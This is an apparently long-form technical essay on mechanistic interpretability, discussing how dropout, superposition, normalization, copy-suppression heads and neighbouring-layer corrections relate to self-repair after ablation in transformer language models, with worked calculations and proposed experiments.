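The first post suggests that spreading a feature over more neurons exposes it to more damage. At a dropout rate of *r*, a feature spread over *n* neurons escapes all damage with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.4, that is 60% for one neuron and 8% for five. But this argument treats losing a fifth of a feature's signal the same as losing all of it. The author gives a better explanation in a reply to a comment, which is that dropout makes each feature's direction vary, so the network cannot pack the directions as tightly.

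Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found the same trend with a measure that does not require knowing the features in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. If *p*ᵢ is direction *i*'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features per neuron is

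ψ = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of neurons. Four equally active directions in two neurons give ψ = 2. In small networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It fell consistently when the researchers added dropout, which they interpret as a reduction in the layer's usable capacity. In larger networks, the result depends on whether the sparse autoencoder finds the features that the network really uses.

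These experiments are evidence against the idea that superposition protects a network from missing neurons. They provide less evidence about attention heads. A commenter on the first post suggested that dropout might reduce superposition within a component while creating redundancy between components. Experiments on an autoencoder with one hidden layer cannot test this.

### Redundancy in the activations

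Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, at first seem to have found the opposite. They treat each layer as a noisy channel and dropout as the erasure of a fraction *D* of its neurons. If a network uses its full capacity *C* with no redundancy, the information that survives *N* layers of dropout is about

*C*(1 − *D*)ᴺ.

An error-correcting code can keep about *C*(1 − *D*) through every layer, where *C* is the capacity and *D* is the dropout rate. With a dropout rate of 20% and ten layers, 80% of the capacity remains with redundancy, compared with 11% without it.

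One way to measure redundancy is to find the independent patterns of variation in a layer's activations and rank them by size. If a few patterns account for most of the variation, many neurons must carry overlapping information. Pattern size falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent α. Between the 10th and the 50th pattern, size falls by a factor of 5 if α is −1 and by a factor of 25 if α is −2, so a more negative exponent means more redundancy. In an image autoencoder trained at dropout rates from 0 to 80%, higher rates generally gave more negative exponents.

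So dropout increased redundancy in these networks and reduced superposition in the toy networks. Both results make sense if redundancy takes up capacity that superposition would otherwise use. Marshall and Kirchner's scheme supports this reading, because it distinguishes a densely packed superposition code, which loses information under dropout, from a code in which neurons respond to several features but leave enough capacity to correct errors.

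In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the exponent stayed above −1 at every depth, which suggests relatively little redundancy of this kind. But the exponent depends on the data as well as the network. Natural images have an exponent of about −1 before any network processes them, and language may vary in many more ways. Isolating the effect of training would require comparison with a matched model trained differently. The exponent also measures correlation between neurons, not how well the network tolerates losing them.

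### Shared neurons without a shortage of room

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition produces such neurons, but Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that they can also arise by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Their presence therefore does not prove that a layer is short of room. Random starting weights sometimes give two features their strongest link to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both links. Regularization (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) and noise in the neurons can both cause this.

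In a layer of *m* neurons, the chance that two particular features start with the same strongest neuron is 1/*m*. With 256 features there are 32,640 pairs, so even a layer of 4,096 neurons would have about eight pairs that share their strongest neuron. Training separates some of these pairs, but others can remain because the two features use the neuron with opposite signs and do not interfere.

This kind of overlap offers no protection, because each feature depends on one neuron and losing that neuron removes two features. Polysemantic neurons occur both in layers that spread each feature across many neurons and in layers that concentrate several features on one neuron, so they are poor evidence of redundancy.

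### Weight-sparse transformers

A transformer with less superposition would make a better test than an autoencoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers removed as much of each model as they could without losing a simple skill. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable loss, and ablating only the parts in a circuit severely damaged the skill.

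This suggests that the rest of the sparse model could not replace the circuit. It does not show that sparse models have less self-repair, because removing a whole circuit also removes any backups inside it. Nobody appears to have measured self-repair after single ablations in matched sparse and dense models.

### Varying superposition directly

Researchers can control superposition in small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons, and making the features sparser increases superposition. The paper tests small input changes designed to cause errors. These changes can exploit many overlaps between features at once, so the results do not predict the effect of losing a neuron. Researchers could delete neurons from the same networks to measure that effect.

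Researchers could also separate superposition from spreading. In these autoencoders, rotating all the feature directions and the decoder together leaves the output and every overlap unchanged. It changes only how widely each feature is spread over the neurons. Researchers could therefore compare deletions in rotated versions of one trained network, then repeat the comparison at different levels of superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) distinguishes positive overlaps, which cause harmful interference, from negative ones, which the ReLU removes. A deletion that turns negative overlaps into positive ones should therefore do the most damage.

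Testing self-repair requires a network with later components that can respond to an ablation. Researchers could train weight-sparse and dense transformers without dropout, stop them at the same loss, and ablate heads with similar direct effects. They would measure the share of the direct effect that later components restore, with the final rescaling held fixed, and use Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation to look for backups. They would also need to measure superposition in each model, because weight sparsity also changes the connections between components. If the interference explanation is right, the dense models should repair more, and holding the suppressing components' outputs at their values from the intact model should remove most of the difference.

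## Self-repair in language models trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues, who found the backup heads of GPT-2 small in 2022, suggested that dropout had produced them. This was plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, and a network that often loses signals during training benefits from having other sources for them. If dropout were the only cause, language models trained without it would show no self-repair.

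### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in such a model. It had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its design followed DeepMind's Chinchilla. Its training involved no dropout and no stochastic depth. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as a sentence that stops just before naming the sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated each layer in turn. After each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of the later layers:

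compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before).

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add substantially more to the logit of the model's preferred token, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

Compensation followed the lost direct effect most closely at attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance between prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was rather than how large, so a response that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 lowered the logit by roughly 0.3.

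This result shows that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues wrote that it disproved the dropout explanation, but dropout could still add to self-repair in models that use it, and could be part of the reason for GPT-2's backup heads.

The result also makes an adaptive origin less likely for this model, because its developers never removed parts during training. The model could have encountered missing layers only through accidental breakage of the kind that the natural dropout conjecture assumes. McGrath and colleagues call the hydra effect a form of "adaptive computation" because later layers adjust during a single run of the model, whereas an adaptive origin in the biologists' sense concerns why that adjustment exists.

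A later layer can compensate for the loss of an attention layer in two ways. Suppose the attention layer adds *x* to a logit. The later layer might cancel this by adding −*x*, and add nothing when the attention layer is missing. Or it might add nothing while the attention layer works, and add *x* when it is missing. Ablating the attention layer leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but in the first case its contribution never reached the output, so there was no loss to compensate for.

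In the Chinchilla-type model, the balance between these responses changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, other attention layers compensated for much of the loss. At layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore mainly evidence about erasure rather than backups.

### Repair of single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They do not report which models were trained with dropout, but *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) states that GPT-2 was and Pythia was not. Many of the later heads in the Pythia models showed self-repair, which confirms that it occurs without dropout when a single head is removed, and outside factual prompts.

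The repair was partial and erratic. In Pythia-410M, for example, two heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Another head in the same model had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage caused by removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all these results. The irregularity is also some evidence that training did not tune a mechanism to replace missing heads, since such a mechanism should overshoot less often.

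Some of the repair occurred where no later component could have responded. The attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although only the final normalization comes after them. In this model, each layer's MLP reads the same input as the attention heads and runs in parallel with them, so it cannot respond to their output.

### Normalization

Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a scaling factor *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a head changes this factor to *S*′ and no later component responds, the logit of the correct token changes by

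Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor. Suppose that the logit is 10, *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and the head loses a direct effect of 0.5. Rescaling the existing logit adds 0.2, and the rescaled loss subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and normalization has repaired 0.19.

This works only if ablating the head shortens the stream. It usually does, because a head with a large direct effect tends to push the stream further in the direction the stream already points. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the stream got shorter on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

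The increase in the correct token's logit overstates the benefit of normalization, because normalization also amplifies the logits of other tokens. In the example above, suppose another token has a logit of 8, to which the ablated head contributed nothing. The correct token led by 2 before the ablation and leads by (9.5 − 8) × 1.02 = 1.53 afterwards, compared with 1.5 without rescaling. Normalization therefore restores 38% of the drop in the correct token's logit but only 6% of the drop in its lead.

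This helps explain why estimates of normalization's importance differ so much. Rushing and Nanda present their figure of about 30% as a rough indication. It is an average share of a head's direct effect, calculated after limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between "true" and "false" answers in four other models and found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Gong and colleagues held GPT-2 small's normalization factors at their values from the intact model and found that about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' ablation effects remained.

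Normalization repair has an intrinsic origin. Engineers build normalization into the network before training to keep activations at a workable scale. Training affects how much it repairs, because the parameters determine how closely each head's output aligns with the residual stream, but the mechanism doesn't require heads to have been missing during training.

Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repair could also be an artefact of the unusual states that ablation creates. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a test of this in an image model that combines attention with another type of layer. It compares ablations with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance, so in that model at least, it was more than a general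 reaction to unfamiliar activations.

### Erasure neurons

Later components, such as those that remove interference, can also repair a loss by subtracting less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In their example, an early component adds *x* to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, so ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*.

This works only if the later neuron reads the early component's output. If a third component drove both, ablating the early one would leave the −0.7*x* in place, and the logit would fall by the full *x*.

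Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair in the last MLP layer to a small number of such neurons. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons. They ablated heads in the layer before it and examined cases in which the head's direct effect was unusually large. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect.

Different neurons compensated on different texts, so erasure is not done by a few neurons reserved for repair. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly after an ablation, and many of these changes cancelled out.

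Training can produce a neuron that works against the correct token, because the loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose earlier layers give a token a probability of 99% in situations where it is correct only 90% of the time. The average loss is then 0.47, using natural logarithms. A later neuron that lowers the probability to 90%, by reducing the token's logit by 2.4 relative to the alternatives, brings the average loss down to 0.33, even though it makes the prediction worse nine times out of ten. Training can therefore favour such a neuron even if every other component always works.

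If this is why erasure neurons exist, their contribution to self-repair is a by-product. But the calculation shows only that such a benefit is possible. McGrath and colleagues suggest another function, that MLP layers clear information from the residual stream once the model no longer needs it. Rushing and Nanda did not test what the neurons were for.

### Copy suppression

The function of one suppressing attention head is much clearer. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10), which lowers the correct name's logit in sentences about Mary and John. They found that in ordinary text it also lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared, which they called copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier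 "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" relatively more likely.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explained, they removed everything the head did except lowering the logits of earlier words that the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They also sampled texts from the 5% where the head reduced the loss most, and 80% of the sampled texts were cases of copy suppression.

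Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head responds to a prediction. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by the time head 10.7 acts, so the head attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from that prediction. Head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer together accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The later head also compensates for the loss of head 10.7, because the unwanted prediction then persists and it suppresses that prediction more.

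McDougall and colleagues offer three reasons, which they call speculative, why such heads might form. The heads may curb overconfidence, which fits the paper's finding that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident while most heads make it more so. They may correct a crude tendency to repeat earlier words. Finally, tied embeddings, which use the same weights to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into logits, tend to make a model predict the current token again, and the heads may correct for this.

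The developers of the Pythia models used neither dropout nor tied embeddings. McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression in these models, so neither feature is necessary for it. Copy suppression was weaker than in GPT-2, but this doesn't show that dropout strengthens it, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in many other ways.

If a head reduces the loss in the intact model, that is enough to explain why training keeps it. Its ability to compensate for missing heads has an intrinsic origin if correcting exaggerated predictions is simply a step in computing the right probabilities. The origin can also be called congruent if the exaggerated predictions are seen as a disturbance that the head buffers. Under either description, training did not favour the head as protection against losing other heads.

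Copy suppression can restore only what the suppressing heads were subtracting. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* shows this limit in GPT-2 XL, where the suppressing heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits. After the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name, later responses restored 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from normalization. When they removed twenty or more heads, the other components restored at least twice as much as weaker suppression did. Components that add more support for the correct answer need a different explanation.

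### Iterative inference

McDougall and colleagues found that when GPT-2's name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore causes the backup heads to attend to the name more and copy it.

The backups do not seem to respond to the predicted name itself. Most backup heads changed little when later heads received the name movers' output without the direction that raises the correct name's logit, so some other part of that output must control these backups.

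Rushing and Nanda suggest that this other part might be a signal that the job is done. Their wider idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. On this view, several heads can do the same job. The earliest head to detect that the job is needed does it, and later heads do whatever is left.

Suppose that the correct logit in such a model should reach 1, and each of four layers adds half of whatever is still missing. The layers add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, for a total of 0.94. Ablating the first layer leaves the other three to add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. The logit falls by 0.06, although the ablated layer's direct effect was 0.5, so the later layers have restored 88% of the loss. This repair requires no spare layers, because each remaining layer still adds half of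 what is missing, and more is now missing when it acts.

The response in this example is also gradual, as it is with Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights. If the first layer adds *a*, the second adds 0.5(1 − *a*), which rises linearly as *a* falls.

Some direct evidence supports iterative inference. In the intact GPT-2 small, the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they have a use besides backup. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads also began copying names in the Mary-and-John task. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because giving a later head an earlier stream is equivalent to ablating everything between the two.

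They also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium to the stream that the same head reads, the head's direct effect decreased. This would be expected if the head's output contained a signal that its task was already done. But other heads contributed more in response to their own output, which the simple version of the hypothesis does not predict.

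Some heads seem to have no backup, which is further evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before, did not appear to be repaired, and neither did heads that attend to the previous token. They describe this as an informal observation and suggest that these tasks may be too basic to leave to a later layer. They also point to circuits in which heads in different layers have to work together, since one later head could not easily replace a step in the middle.

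Gong and colleagues' tests cast some doubt on the observation about induction heads. After they removed induction heads, the heads with higher conditional co-ablation scores tended to carry slightly more repair, but the correlation was weak, so how much repair induction heads receive remains uncertain.

### Layers that correct their neighbours

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for correction in models with nothing removed, by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

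To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, they scaled the previous layer's output before passing it on. When they doubled that output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output pointed in the same direction as the missing vector and partly replaced it. This reversal was strongest in the earlier layers. The response was nearly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues found for their smaller components.

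Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several interpretations of a token, and the next layer removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in the number 1,808,202, the candidates might include hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer could use the surrounding digits to narrow these down. They did not test this idea directly, but they found that the correction almost completely cancelled some parts of the earlier layer's output and strengthened others, which uniform shrinking could not explain.

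The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, both of which have dropout after their attention and MLP layers. If corrections between neighbours are a source of self-repair, this is the opposite of what the dropout explanation predicts. Dropout could discourage such corrections, because the variance it adds grows with the square of each contribution. Contributions of 1 and −0.7 add up to 0.3, but their squares sum to 1.49, whereas the square of a single contribution of 0.3 is 0.09. But GPT-2 small also has strong copy suppression, so dropout doesn't eliminate all opposition between components. The model families also differ in other ways, so only a controlled comparison could show whether dropout matters.

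### Repair across training, size and data

These corrections develop during the initial training on text; architecture alone does not produce them. Patrawala and colleagues examined versions of the language model OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training. After 5% of training, neighbouring layers did not consistently oppose each other. By 21%, those in the middle of the network did, and the opposition grew stronger and spread to more layers as training continued. Ahmad and colleagues found that the compensating components they studied behaved much the same before and after developers trained the models to follow instructions.

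The suppressing heads may have developed to correct an overshoot in the correct name's lead. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports tests of six Pythia models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on the Mary-and-John task. In the four smaller models, the lead rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell. The researchers followed four of the six models through training and found that suppression broadly strengthened and weakened along with this overshoot. But they only observed the two changing together, and showing that the overshoot caused the suppression would require an experiment that prevented the overshoot during training.

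In the same models, the largest restored less of a loss than the smallest, although larger models should restore more if spare capacity produces active repair. When the researchers removed enough of each model's retrieval heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the smallest model restored 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, and the largest restored only about 0.12. One reason was that the largest model had less suppression to release: its suppressing heads subtracted about 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest.

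The larger models still had backups, however. In a second test, removing 0.85 logits from the 12-billion-parameter model lowered the correct name's lead by 0.58. When the researchers prevented the heads that responded most from changing, the lead fell by 0.88. The changes in those heads had therefore reduced the damage, but changes elsewhere may have partly offset them. The comparison covers only one task, and larger models also predict text better, so size was not the only difference. Even so, it does not support the idea that excess parameters create active repair.

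Training data can also affect self-repair. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained two identical transformers on separate sets of artificial sequences with the same surface statistics. In one set, a hidden variable influenced the whole sequence, much as a topic influences a text, and every segment contained separate clues to it. The other set had no such variable. The hydra effect was significantly stronger in the transformer trained with the hidden variable, a difference that the transformers' design cannot explain because it was the same in both.

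Larger models gave a similar result. Models trained on an artificial language with a hierarchical grammar developed the hydra effect, as did OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text. A model trained on sequences in which each token depended only on a few preceding ones did not develop it.

Their explanation is that several parts of a text often support the same conclusion, and that extra evidence has diminishing returns. Suppose two clues each favour a topic at odds of 9 to 1. Together they give odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If a component that reads one clue is missing, the probability is still 90%. However, the component that reads the other clue does not change its output, so the tolerance in this example is passive. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the correct token's score does not fall at all on average after such a loss. McGrath and colleagues measured only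 partial repair, so those assumptions cannot fully describe real language models.

Still, the experiment is close to the controlled comparison that biologists would like to make, and it shows that self-repair depends on what a network has learned to do. But the experiment doesn't fully separate an intrinsic origin from a congruent one. The sequences with a hidden variable required a different computation, which could be more robust in itself. They may also have varied more in which clues were available, and robustness to missing clues could then have protected the network against missing components.

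### Why a component formed and what it does now

A head can serve as a backup without having formed for that purpose. In a model trained without dropout, no head is ever missing during normal use, so self-repair doesn't reduce the loss there. A backup head therefore probably persists because of something it does while the model is intact. Head 10.7 improves predictions on ordinary text, and the backup name movers copy names in other contexts. These uses are enough to explain why training would keep both kinds of head.

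They don't fully explain why a backup head responds to the name movers. One possible reason is variation in ordinary text. Most heads have large direct effects on only a few tokens, so later heads often receive a stream to which a particular earlier head has added almost nothing. This may be much like the stream they receive when that head is ablated. If an earlier head sometimes misses a name that is in the text, training will favour a later head that copies the name only in those cases. The later head would then also compensate when the earlier head is ablated, even though no head was missing during training.

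That would be a congruent origin, with variation in the text corresponding to a variable environment. Ahmad and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since the response was linear within the range of signals that occurs on real prompts and levelled off well outside it. Researchers could test the idea by training models on artificial text and varying how often the earlier heads fail. If the idea is right, models whose earlier heads fail more often should show more self-repair, even with the same architecture and no dropout.

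Dropout could add to self-repair where developers use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover head in GPT-2 small grew with further training on the Mary-and-John task. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit increased the number of backup heads, but it does not test this. A simple test would be to repeat the extra training with dropout switched off. Any growth in self-repair during that run would need another cause, and a difference between the two runs would show how much dropout adds in a model that already has backups.

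If a head improved predictions on no text while the model was intact but restored the output when another head was missing, it would be hard to avoid concluding that training had selected it as a backup. GPT-2's backup name movers don't fit this description. Researchers could look for such heads by ablating each head in an intact model over a large and varied sample of text, keeping those whose removal never raises the loss, and then using conditional co-ablation to see which of them matter after other heads are gone. Finding them only in models trained with dropout would be good evidence for selection.
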